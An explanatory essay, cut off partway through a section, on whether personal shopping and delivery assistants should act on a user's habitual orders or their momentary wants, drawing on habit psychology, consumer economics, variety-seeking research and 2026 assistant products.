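# Should personal assistants act on habitual or momentary preferences?

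## The choice between a user's usual order and what they want now

A personal assistant is software that keeps a record of one user and makes suggestions or takes actions for them. Shopping and food delivery assistants use this record to predict orders, since people often buy the same things. A prediction that fits a person's routine can still be wrong about what they want today, so designers have to decide how much an assistant should suggest or do based on that routine.

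Suppose a user has ordered the same curry on 16 of the last 20 Fridays, and it is now Friday, a little before the usual hour. The assistant can suggest the curry with a button that places the order, ask what the user would like, order the curry and charge the user's card, or stay silent. If this Friday is like the last 20, there is an 80% chance that the user will want the curry, but the count alone can't show whether today is an exception. Some mistakes are also worse than others. The user can dismiss an unwanted suggestion at a glance, but an unwanted order means they have paid for a meal they didn't want. If the assistant stays silent when the user does want the curry, they need a few extra taps to order it.

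### Habits, preferences and wants

Psychologists define a habit more strictly than most people do, as a tendency, built by repetition, to do the same thing when the same cue appears. The psychologist Bas Verplanken's definition, which *Pro-environmental habits* adopts, adds that the response is automatic and was learned in stable surroundings. For the curry, the cue might be the hour, the end of the working week or the sight of the app's home screen. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes habits, which a cue sets off without the person having the goal in mind, from goal-directed actions, which people perform because they remember the goal and value it.

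*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* illustrates the difference between goal-directed and habitual action with Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If Tom drinks the beer to get drunk, another drink with the same effect will do as well. If the beer is a habit, whether he drinks it depends more on the setting than on whether he wants to get drunk. The Friday curry could be either, and the order history would show the same sixteen entries in both cases. Someone who orders it for the heat would accept a hot curry from another restaurant. Someone who orders it by habit might do so on a Friday when they are barely hungry, and forget it on a Friday away from home.

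People outside psychology use "habit" more loosely. According to *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, lay definitions mostly describe behaviour that is frequent, persistent or automatic, while scientific ones also state what causes it. *Pro-environmental habits* notes that even researchers often use "habit" simply as a measure of repeated past behaviour. An order history alone can establish a habit only in the loose sense.

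A habitual preference is one that an assistant infers from a user's repeated past choices, and the inference may be mistaken. It relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 so that economists could work from observed purchases instead of utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty. If a shopper buys one thing when another was available and affordable, the economist infers that the shopper prefers the thing bought. Under this assumption, the order history shows that the user preferred the curry to the rest of the menu on sixteen evenings, and preferred something else, or no delivery at all, on four. To infer that the user prefers the curry tonight, the assistant must also assume that tonight resembles the sixteen.

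The user's momentary want is what they would choose now if the options were open and the assistant suggested nothing. Suggestions are excluded because a user who taps a picture of the curry may have wanted it already, or may want it because of the picture, and the tap looks the same either way. A considered preference is what the user wants on reflection, knowing the relevant facts, which might include what twenty weeks of deliveries have cost or that some vegetables in the fridge will not last until Monday.

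A user's habit, habitual preference, momentary preference and considered preference can all differ on a single evening. Suppose the user's Friday habit is, strictly, to open the app and tap the first tile. That tile has always shown the curry, but this week the restaurant has put dumplings there. If nothing interrupts the habit, the user will order dumplings. An assistant that follows the habitual preference will offer the curry. But the user has a cold and, if asked, would say noodle soup. On reflection, they would rather cook the vegetables and put the money towards a holiday. On an ordinary Friday, the curry might fit all four, and then it makes no difference which one the assistant follows.

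A proactive suggestion is an offer the assistant makes without a request from the user. A default is what happens if the user does nothing. The same prediction about what a user wants can lead to either one. If the assistant sends a notification that reads "Your usual curry?", it is making a proactive suggestion, and a user who ignores it gets no curry. If it sends a message that the curry will arrive at seven unless the user cancels, it is making the curry the default.

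### Evidence, authority and influence

"Should the assistant act on habit?" runs together three questions, and people who disagree about the answer may be answering different ones.

One question is what the user wants, which is a matter of evidence. That evidence includes the sixteen curries the user has ordered, the weather, the user's calendar, what they had for lunch, and their reply if the assistant asks. Better data can improve the answer. Engineers can test it, at least for momentary wants, by recording a prediction without showing it to the user and comparing it with what the user then picks.

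Designers also face an ethical question about which of a person's wants the assistant should serve when those wants conflict. More data will not settle this. Even if an assistant knows for certain that the user wants soup now but would, on reflection, rather cook, its designers still have to decide whether it should help order the soup or mention cooking. Some people will say that dinner is the user's own business and that the assistant should order what they feel like eating. Others will say that a helpful friend would bring up cooking at least once.

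The remaining question is how a suggestion affects later wants. Suppose the assistant offers the curry every Friday at six and the user accepts ten times in a row. The user has now ordered curry on 26 of 30 Fridays, and the share has risen from 80 to 87 percent. It would have risen just as much if the user had wanted something else on several of those evenings but took the curry because it was on the screen. The notification itself may also have become a cue to order curry.

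People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A company might find that customers accept nine in ten of the orders its assistant proposes. The assistant may predict well, or people may tend to accept whatever they are offered, but either way the figure doesn't show whether the assistant should have proposed those orders. Conversely, someone who is sure that an assistant should act on a user's considered preferences still has to find out what they are, and the user's past dinner orders may be poor evidence of them.

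### Assistants that predict orders or make purchases in 2026

Several companies now offer assistants that face a version of the Friday decision, and these assistants can draw on a user's history in more than one way. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), describes three. With long-term memory, the software stores details about a user or summaries of past conversations. With retrieval, it looks up data such as a purchase history while composing an answer. With user modelling, AI models compress a person's behaviour into a profile that predicts what the person will do and can prompt suggestions. Sampson and Bogen write that it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a profile captures, let alone give users control over them. A habitual preference for curry may therefore shape an assistant's offers even if its record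 never states that the user likes curry.

On June 3, 2026, Gopuff, which delivers groceries and household goods from its own warehouses in as little as 15 minutes, announced a shopping assistant called Go. Gopuff built it with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using SpaceXAI's models, 13 years of data on hundreds of millions of orders, and live signals from the social network X. As soon as a customer opens the app, Go prepares a cart based on their order history, the time of day, their location and what Gopuff calls real-time indicators. Returning customers can check out with a single tap. Go also predicts when shoppers are running low on items such as coffee or paper towels, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026). Gopuff writes that Go learns each customer's "shopping habits", using "habits" loosely to mean patterns in purchases.

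Besides using the prepared cart, customers can type or speak requests such as "Snacks under 100 calories", which lets them state a want that their past orders do not show. Go also has a TikTok-style scrolling feed that places products in generated scenes, such as wings and drinks in a living room when there is a big game in the customer's city, or hot chocolate on a snowy afternoon. Gopuff presents the feed as a way to discover new items, so its purpose is to prompt wants as well as predict them.

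In the announcement, Yakir Gola, Gopuff's co-founder and co-chief executive, said the greatest friction left in commerce is not delivery but "the moment before: the thinking, the deciding, the remembering." How well "friction" describes that moment depends on the purchase. Few people would miss having to remember paper towels. But deciding on the Friday dinner is also when the user would notice that they want soup or remember the vegetables, and a cart prepared in advance could spare them a nuisance or cut that moment short. Gopuff gives no figures on how often customers buy the prepared cart unchanged. Since November 2026, people have also been able to order from Gopuff in a chat with Muse, Meta's assistant, as Bussey (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff and deliver them*.

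Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, handles more of the steps between suggesting a product and buying it. When Amazon launched the assistant in May 2026, it gave "add my regular dog treats" as an example of a request that the software fills from past orders. Customers can also use a feature called Scheduled Actions to set up recurring tasks, such as restocking pet food or detergent. The assistant can put the items in the cart, and the customer reviews them and pays. Customers can also attach conditions, as in Amazon's example of adding a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the last two months. The second condition helps prevent an unwanted repeat purchase.

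The same assistant can also complete a purchase. A customer can tell it to buy a T-shirt when the price is $15 or less. Amazon says it will then check prices regularly and, when the price reaches the target, either send an alert or buy the shirt with the customer's default payment method. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested this feature, Auto Buy, when the assistant was still called Rufus. The customer had to tick a box to consent and had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped, so the purchase went through by default once the price fell. Auto Buy follows an explicit instruction rather than a habit, since the customer names both the product and the price. But it has the same problem as the curry, because weeks may pass before the purchase, and the assistant acts on what the customer wanted when they gave the instruction.

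Google's assistants have mostly kept a confirmation step. In November 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) introduced a service that watches an item's price and offers to buy it when the price fits the user's budget, but buys only after the user confirms the purchase and shipping details. A few months later, Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) invited users to ask the Gemini assistant to "reorder your last meal on DoorDash", a food-delivery service. This is very close to the Friday case, but if the user's latest order was one of the four exceptions, the command would bring that meal instead of the curry.

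Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) describes a payment protocol that lets users tell an agent which brands and products they want and how much it may spend. The agent pays only when a purchase meets those criteria. According to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* (2026), an April 2026 version added "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent can make on its own, for instance for limited-release tickets.

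Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (November 17, 2026) that Tasks, Gemini's mode for carrying out errands, was now free in six countries. It can draw on a user's emails, calendar, photos and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), and users can set a hard spending cap. Gemini still pauses for confirmation before it clicks "Buy".

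After Go fills a cart or Gemini pauses, the customer has to act to complete the purchase. Auto Buy spends money without a further tap, within limits the customer set beforehand. As the companies describe them, none of these products would order the curry just because of the sixteen earlier orders. Each needs either a tap on the day or an instruction in advance.

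## What repeated choices show about a person's preferences

The user who ordered curry on 16 of 20 Fridays may like it better than anything else on the menu. They may also order it out of habit, or because they have never tried the restaurant two doors down. Psychologists and economists try to tell such cases apart by checking whether people's behaviour changes when something else does, such as the quality of the food or the price.

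### Actions that continue after the outcome loses its value

The standard way to distinguish a goal-directed action from a habit is the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a chemical that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it can't learn anything new during the test. After moderate training, rats that no longer want the pellets press less, which shows that their pressing was goal-directed. After long training, they keep pressing, which shows that the pressing has become a habit.

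In people, the cue for a habit can be a place, the action that usually comes just before, or a person who is usually there, according to Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals*. To test whether such cues could make people eat food they disliked, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave 98 people at a campus cinema popcorn that was either an hour old or a week old. The participants believed they were there to rate film trailers. After 15 minutes of trailers, the researchers weighed the leftover popcorn and asked the participants how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

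Participants in the study rated the stale popcorn 2.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 for the fresh. People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, but they ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. People with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale.

Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. Even those with strong cinema habits ate about 23 points less of the stale popcorn. In a second experiment, 89 cinema-goers held boxes with a handle that left only one hand free for eating. Strong-habit participants who ate with their usual hand again made no clear distinction between stale and fresh. Those who had to use the other hand ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

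These results are good evidence that people can keep consuming something they dislike in a familiar setting, but not that people with strong habits ignore quality altogether. In the first experiment, the estimate for these people in the cinema was about 10 points lower for stale popcorn than for fresh, though the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also holding free popcorn, whereas ordering a curry takes more steps and costs money, so a user has more chances to notice that they don't want it.

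People's repeated actions also become habits less easily than the rat experiments suggest. In their review of the field, de Wit and colleagues found only one published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. Their own five attempts to produce the effect all failed. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The students with more practice pressed it no more often than the others. Longer training also made no difference when the threat was a loud noise, when the task involved rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the original experiment, where people pressed keys for snacks.

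Later researchers have had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' phones and found that longer training produced habits. But the most engaged participants, who had received more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. However, the experimenters had to exclude 30 to 50 percent of participants and have not yet compared the results with habits in daily life. Repetition can create habits, but an assistant can't assume that the people who use it most often are the most habitual.

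Asking users why they repeat an order may not settle the matter either. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that when a cue brings a response to mind, people may mistake that response for their own choice or intention. In a pilot for the popcorn study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good.

### When repetition changes what a person likes

Economists use "habit" for a different process, in which consuming something makes a person want more of it later. They model this with a habit stock, a running total of past consumption that fades with time. A simple version is

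S(t+1) = (1 − δ) × S(t) + c(t)

where S(t) is the stock in week t, c(t) is how much the person consumes that week, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each week. Suppose δ is 0.25 and someone eats one curry a week. Their stock rises towards 4, the level at which the weekly curry exactly replaces what fades. If they then stop for four weeks, it falls to about 1.3.

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models a person's enjoyment at any moment as depending on what they consume now and on a stock built up by past consumption, called "consumption capital". A habit forms when a larger stock increases the extra enjoyment the person gets from consuming the good again. For example, a curry tastes better to someone who has got used to its spices, so they order it again, and the stock grows.

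Becker and Murphy argue that a habit can be rational, meaning that the person follows a consistent plan to maximise their utility over time. Suppose soup would give a user 10 units of enjoyment tonight and curry only 9, but eating the curry would add half a unit to each of the next four Friday curries. With those later gains, the curry is worth 11 units, so a user who plans ahead will choose it. The same reasoning covers harmful habits. A rational consumer takes into account the later harm from consuming more today and may still go ahead.

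There is some evidence that shoppers plan ahead in this way. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, tested the idea on household purchases of packaged goods. Their data did not fit a model in which shoppers ignore how buying a brand now will affect their later choices, though the shoppers gave less weight to the future than market interest rates would imply. These results do not show that each person's habits are good for them.

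If a user's Friday curry is a habit in the economists' sense, eating it often has made them enjoy it more, and the assistant has a good reason to offer it. In the popcorn study, however, people with strong habits liked the popcorn no better than anyone else did. If the curry is that kind of habit, an assistant that relies on the order history will overestimate how much the user likes it.

### Stable taste or state dependence

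Even if a user enjoys every curry, two rival explanations could account for the repeated orders. One is stable taste, meaning the user prefers curry and would choose it about as often whatever they ordered last week. The other is state dependence, meaning that having chosen an option before changes the chance of choosing it again.

Stable taste and state dependence can produce the same number of curry orders. A user with stable taste might have an 80% chance of ordering curry every Friday. For a user with state dependence, the chance might be 90% after a Friday with curry and 40% after a Friday without. In the long run, the second user also orders curry on 80% of Fridays, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The two users differ after an interruption. If the restaurant closes for one Friday, the first user is still 80% likely to order curry the next week, while the second is only 40% likely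 to, and that chance takes several weeks to return to about 80%.

Repeat purchases alone don't show that buying a brand makes people likelier to buy it again, because people have different tastes. If half of all households always buy one brand of margarine and half always buy another, the last purchase predicts the next one perfectly, even though no purchase has affected any other. Tastes can also drift, so a household on a diet might buy the same low-fat brand for two months and then stop.

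Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used supermarket purchase records to separate households' tastes from the effect of their last purchase. Their statistical model allows tastes to differ widely between households, and price changes help to distinguish the two influences. A discount can lead a household to try a rival brand without changing its underlying taste. If the household is still more likely to buy that brand after the discount ends than it was before, the earlier purchase seems to be the reason.

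Dubé and colleagues found that past purchases did have such an effect. Their data fitted loyalty, in which buying a brand itself makes the household favour it. The data did not fit the explanations that shoppers stick with a brand because looking for alternatives takes effort, or because they have learned how good it is and know less about its rivals. An assistant could solve the problem by showing users the alternatives if they repeat orders only because searching is tedious, but not if past orders have changed what they like.

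Other economists have questioned how much state dependence there is. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* studied hurricanes that emptied shop shelves and forced people to switch brands. Purchases returned to their earlier pattern immediately, with no detectable effect of the switch. The researchers did detect an effect when they applied the usual price-based method to the same product category. The hurricanes provide a cleaner test because shoppers can respond to a discount in ways that a stock-out rules out, such as waiting for it, but they cover an unusual period. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common ways of handling purchases made before the data begin can misstate the effect by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

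Kong and colleagues proved that choice data alone can never rule out zero state dependence. With some additional assumptions, they estimated that habitual brand loyalty explains between 10.8% and 72.2% of purchases across the categories they studied. That range is very wide even though it comes from data on many households, and an assistant with twenty Fridays of data from one user has far less.

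### Whether the usual option was the best one

A person can have a stable taste and still choose badly because they don't know what else is available. A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 gave economists a chance to test this. It closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of two days, so many commuters had to find another way to work. All the stations reopened on the third day, so anyone who had already been using their best route could go back to it.

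Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after a London Underground strike, focusing on those who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before it. A week after the strike ended, people who had changed their journey during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be using a different journey from their original one than people who had not. So around one in 20 of those who changed seem to have found a journey they preferred.

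That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more willing to switch anyway. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared commuters who had one of their usual stations closed by the strike with those who did not, the difference was 2.6 points. They think this figure is too low, because their data did not show where people changed trains and so missed some commuters whose routes the strike had blocked.

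Commuters might have kept their new routes through state dependence, as they had their old ones. Larcom and colleagues consider this unlikely, because two days is a short time to form a habit and many commuters went on experimenting before they settled. One person who normally travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two stations before choosing Elverson Road. Commuters who had changed their journey during the strike also had shorter trips afterwards, by an average of about 20 seconds on a trip of roughly 32 minutes. That average includes the large majority who went back to their old route.

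Why hadn't they found the better routes earlier? Part of the answer seems to be the Underground map, which distorts distances. Commuters from areas where the map was more misleading were generally more likely to change their route for good. Larcom and colleagues also considered whether trying a new route was simply not worth the trouble. In the standard theory of search, a person should try an alternative as long as the cost of trying is less than the expected gain:

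cost of trying < E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here z is the value of the current route, x is the unknown value of the new one, and E means the average over what x might turn out to be. The formula uses the maximum because a commuter who dislikes the new route can go back and lose only the cost of trying it. Valuing the time saved over four years, Larcom and colleagues calculated that one day's experiment would have to cost a commuter more than £380 to justify staying put, which they find implausibly high. They conclude in the published abstract that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour. The £380 figure assumes that commuters expected the gains that the strike later revealed. People who trusted the map would have expected smaller gains, but their daily journeys were still poor evidence that they had compared the routes.

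Health insurance is a more expensive example. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that had changed its staff health insurance. As he explains in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), he compared two groups of about 1,500 employees who had joined the firm a year apart and were almost identical demographically. In the second year, the premium for comprehensive cover went up. Many of the earlier group had this cover as their default, while the new arrivals had to choose a plan at the new prices. Far fewer of the new arrivals ended up with comprehensive cover.

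Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. That figure depends on his model of their health risks and attitudes to risk, but the difference between the two groups does not. Liu and Zou (2026) found a similar pattern in Switzerland in *Little Learning, Large Inertia*. People who could keep their existing plan were 14 percentage points more likely than new enrollees to have what economists call a dominated deductible, meaning that other deductibles on offer would have served them better. Inertia grew with the years people had spent in the market rather than with their age. In cases like this, a long record of choices can be worse evidence of a person's preferences than their first choice.

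In Handel's simulations, policies that reduced this inertia helped employees pick plans that suited them better but lowered overall welfare. Welfare fell because of adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher expected medical costs to choose more generous insurance. Inertia had kept some healthy people in the comprehensive plan, where their premiums helped pay for sicker colleagues' care. As healthy people leave such a plan, its average cost rises, the premium goes up, and more people leave.

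The result depends on the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* modelled California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate and payments compensate insurers with sicker customers. There, removing inertia also worsened adverse selection, but it made insurers compete harder. Average premiums fell by 13.2% and welfare rose by $902 per person a year. In both markets, the old plan is poor evidence of what a person wants now. Whether it would be good for everyone to switch is a separate question that hardly arises with dinner, since one user's choice of meal has little effect on the price another user pays.

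### The argument that repeated choice is the best evidence

People who trust order histories usually rely on an argument like this:

1. When people pick an option while others are open to them, they prefer it.
2. When they keep picking it, the preference is stable, and is neither a passing mood nor an effect of their earlier picks.
3. They know enough about the alternatives to make a real comparison.
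4. Today's circumstances resemble those in which they chose before.
5. No other evidence is better, because choosing costs people something and talk is cheap.

If all this is true, the record of repeated choices is the best guide to what a person prefers today.

The popcorn experiment gives reason to doubt that people prefer what they pick, at least when they have strong habits and are in a familiar setting. However, attempts to train habits in the laboratory have failed, which is a reason not to extend that doubt to every repeated order. Employees in Handel's study who kept their plan by default may not have picked anything that year, so it could be a mistake to count this as a new choice. An assistant would make the same mistake if it counted twenty weekly deliveries that a user set up once as twenty separate decisions.

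If Dubé and colleagues are right about state dependence, the early curries made the later ones more likely, so the sixteen choices are not independent evidence that the user prefers curry. An assistant's own suggestions could add to this effect. But if eating curry has made the user like it more, that preference is now real. State dependence therefore casts more doubt on how the preference arose, and how long it would survive a break, than on what the user would enjoy tonight.

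The Underground study gives the strongest evidence against the assumption that people know their alternatives. Those commuters had a strong reason to find a good route and made the same journey every working day, yet some still missed a better one. A user who orders dinner once a week has less practice and less at stake. The assumption that circumstances have stayed the same is weakest in light of the insurance studies, where premiums rose and many employees kept the plan they had chosen at the old price. With food, earlier choices can themselves change the circumstances, because people often enjoy a dish less when they have eaten it recently.

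Asking people a direct question can give better evidence of their preferences than watching what they choose. Neal and colleagues asked people how much they liked the popcorn they had just eaten, and this single question showed that habitual popcorn eaters disliked the stale popcorn, which was not clear from their half-empty boxes. People are probably better at answering that question than at explaining why they eat popcorn in general.

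A good argument for following habits is that they save effort and often reflect earlier learning. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) reports that diary studies indicate much of everyday action is habitual repetition. Nobody could deliberate about all of it. Habits usually begin when people repeat actions that get them something they want. The Friday curry may have started with a month of trying different restaurants, which the user has since forgotten. *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology* (Wood, 2017) adds that habits help people control their own behaviour and reach long-term goals. An assistant that treated every routine as suspect would make users repeat work they had already done.

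This reply is strongest when people find out quickly that a habit has stopped working. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. The habit had served him well, and when he realises his mistake, he walks a few extra steps to another door. The employees in Handel's study had no such signal, so they could go on losing money year after year.

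The curry falls somewhere in between. The user will notice if the restaurant gets worse, but they won't learn from eating a good curry that they would have enjoyed the soup more. So the four Fridays when they ordered something else or skipped delivery are useful evidence. If they tried other dishes on those evenings and then went back to the curry, they had something to compare it with. Someone who has ordered it on all twenty Fridays has a more regular record, but that record is weaker evidence of what they think of the rest of the menu.

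## Why people want something different from usual

On four of the last twenty Fridays, the user did not order the curry. Whether tonight will be another exception depends partly on what caused those four, and an order history rarely shows causes. *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) gives an example from a soft-drink diary. Over six days, the drinker had Coke twice and then switched every day, to Dr Pepper, 7-Up, Pepsi and club soda. Only the 7-Up was for a change of pace, although the diary alone makes her look like someone who loves variety. When the researcher asked, she explained that the Dr Pepper was on offer, she had the Pepsi only because she couldn't get a Coke, and she wanted the club soda to mix with Scotch.

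### Four reasons for an exception

Apart from sudden impulses, someone might not want their usual order for four main reasons. They may have had it too recently (satiation). They may be curious about something they have never tried. Their circumstances may have changed, for example because they have a cold or a guest who doesn't eat spicy food. Or they may want variety for its own sake, and switch even though they would enjoy the usual dish more.

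People can want variety for reasons that have little to do with the food. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes research in which people bought more varied items when others were watching, apparently because they expected a varied choice to make a better impression. Gullo (2019) found that variety-seeking also changes with the time of day, as the body's arousal rises and falls.

An assistant would need different evidence to recognise each reason, and each implies something different about next week.

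| Reason | What the assistant would have to observe | What the user will probably want next Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Everything the user ate in the last few days, including meals bought elsewhere, and whether they enjoy the curry more after a gap | The curry, if they have had a break from it |
| Curiosity | An order from somewhere new, how much the user liked it, and whether they went back | Whichever dish they liked better |
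| Changed circumstances | The cold, the guest or the higher price | The curry, if the change was temporary |
| Variety for its own sake | Switches to familiar dishes that the user enjoys less, with no recent curry to explain them | Hard to predict |

Curiosity is the easiest of these to see in an order history. McAlister describes earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly from a set of unfamiliar products. At first they worked through the options systematically, and later they alternated among a few favourites. So an order from an untried restaurant suggests curiosity, while a return to a familiar dish suggests one of the other reasons. But people may also go back to a familiar product out of curiosity, to check that their usual choice is still better.

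People can also seek variety in some attributes of a product while staying loyal to others, a pattern that *A Model of Balanced Choice Behavior* allows for. For example, a user might always order from the same restaurant but never order the same dish twice in a row. An assistant that tracks only dishes will miss this user's strong habit of ordering from one restaurant.

### How enjoyment falls and recovers

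A fading total like the economists' habit stock can also describe satiation, if a larger total makes the next helping less enjoyable instead of more. A simple version is

enjoyment tonight = full enjoyment − s × R

R tomorrow = ½ × (R today + helpings eaten today)

Here R stands for recent consumption, which halves every day, and s is how much enjoyment a person loses for each unit of it.

Suppose s is 6 and a user gets 10 units of enjoyment from a curry when they haven't had one for a long time, and 8 from noodle soup, which they haven't eaten lately. If they had a curry on Thursday, R is 0.5 on Friday, so another curry would give them 10 − 6 × 0.5 = 7 units, and the soup is the better choice. If they last had a curry on Wednesday, R is 0.25 and the curry gives 8.5 units, so it is better than the soup. If they last had one the previous Friday, R is below 0.01 and the curry gives almost the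 full 10 units.

The second-favourite dish becomes the better choice when satiation reduces enjoyment of the favourite by more than the usual difference between the two. In the example, that difference is 2 units, and only a curry eaten the day before reduces enjoyment of the next one by enough. If the user liked the soup almost as much as the curry, at 9.5 units, the soup would be the better choice for three days after every curry.

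McAlister's model, which appeared as a journal article in 1982, works with the attributes of a product, such as sweetness or caffeine, instead of with whole products. For each attribute, a person has a stock left over from recent consumption and an ideal level. The contribution of one attribute to their liking for a drink is

− w × (stock + amount in the drink − ideal)²

where w is the importance of the attribute to that person. The contribution is at its highest, zero, when the drink would bring the stock exactly to the ideal level. Someone who has just had several Pepsis and a Dr Pepper is therefore less likely to want a Coke than someone who has been drinking 7-Up and Sprite, although neither has had a Coke. In the same way, a Thai lunch could put a user off an Indian dinner, and a record of past dinners would not show why.

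McAlister tested the model on 36 business students. For 81 days in 1978, they reported twice a week which soft drinks they had drunk and ranked ten brands by how much they wanted each at that moment. She fitted the model to the first 50 days, and it predicted the students' choices in the last 30 better than models that treated each choice as independent of earlier ones. The sample was small, and McAlister chose the daily halving arbitrarily because her method could not estimate the rate. In *Satiation and switching*, Sarigöllü (1998) later developed a way to estimate the rate from purchase data.

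McAlister also explains how ignoring satiation can lead to bad recommendations. Suppose someone chooses a very sweet drink one time and an unsweetened one the next because they have had enough sugar. A model that averages the two choices would recommend a moderately sweet drink, which the person didn't want either time. An assistant could make the same mistake by offering a mild curry to someone who alternates between a very hot one and plain soup.

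How quickly enjoyment recovers depends on the food. In a Dutch study cited by Galak and colleagues (discussed below), 105 people ate a meat sauce at home once a week for ten weeks. Even with a week between meals, they grew more bored with it and liked it less. Those who always got the same flavour tired of it most, and those who could choose among three flavours tired of it least. *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake* (Hetherington, Bell and Rolls, 2000) found that people who repeatedly ate chocolate came to like it less, but people who repeatedly ate french fries did not. Neither group ate less of the food in the laboratory, so the amount a person eats may not show that they are getting bored.

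These results make it risky to assume that a week is always long enough for the effect of a meal to wear off. If half the effect of a curry lasted a week instead of a day, the soup in the example would be the better choice on every Friday that followed a curry. However, the Dutch participants ate a sauce that researchers gave them, whereas someone who freely orders the same dish on 16 Fridays out of 20 has probably settled on one that they tire of slowly, unless they order it out of habit.

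### Planning more variety than one wants

People who choose several meals or snacks in advance tend to pick more variety than they want when the time comes. *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Simonson, 1990) describes an experiment in which students chose snacks for three different days. Among those who chose all three at the start, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one on each day. Simonson suggested that people who choose in advance are unsure what they will want later, and that taking one of each simplifies the decision.

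In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) repeated the experiment with 378 students and snacks spaced a week apart. When students chose all three snacks at once, 45% picked three different ones and 18% picked the same one three times. When they chose week by week, 8% picked three different ones and 46% picked the same one each time.

Read and Loewenstein then tested whether the extra variety was sensible. If people were hedging because they were unsure of their tastes, letting them sample every snack beforehand should have reduced the variety, but it made no difference. Reminding the students who chose week by week of their earlier choices did not lead them to pick more variety, so they were not simply forgetting what they had eaten.

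The clearest evidence that people had planned too much variety came in the second and third weeks, when the researchers asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. The students could not swap. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those moved towards less variety. With six snacks on offer, random changes of mind would more often have increased variety.

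People seem to want something different partly because they imagine the meals as closer together than they are. They picture eating a second chocolate bar right after the first, though a week will have passed. In another experiment, 122 graduate students made hypothetical snack choices for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who chose for the weeks first picked an average of 2.17 different snacks for the three weeks. Those who chose for the days first, which drew their attention to the longer gap between weekly snacks, picked an average of 1.90 for the weeks.

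People also tend to pick more variety when they make several choices at once. On Halloween in 1993, children calling at two neighbouring houses chose either two chocolate bars at one house or one at each. All 13 children who chose both at one house picked two different kinds, compared with 12 of the 25 who chose one at each. The study was small, and the researchers assigned children mostly by the direction they were walking. But satiation can't explain the difference, because the choices at separate houses were less than a minute apart.

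In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, Simonson and Winer (1992) found in supermarket records that people who bought more yogurt at once were more likely to include flavours they did not usually buy. Similarly, if an assistant asks a user on Sunday to choose a week of dinners, the user will probably choose a more varied list than they would night by night. The list is good evidence of what the user thinks a week of dinners should look like, but weaker evidence of what they will want on Friday. The plan may still be better for them, since a varied diet has benefits that people don't notice at a single meal.

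### Leaving a favourite too soon

People also switch away from favourites when they choose one thing at a time. In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) had 59 people choose and rate 20 songs in sequence. People chose from three songs ten times, and from a set with three additional songs they had already rated lower the other ten times. They picked the best-rated song available 49.9% of the time from the smaller set and 35.3% of the time from the larger one, and they enjoyed the songs less when choosing from the larger set.

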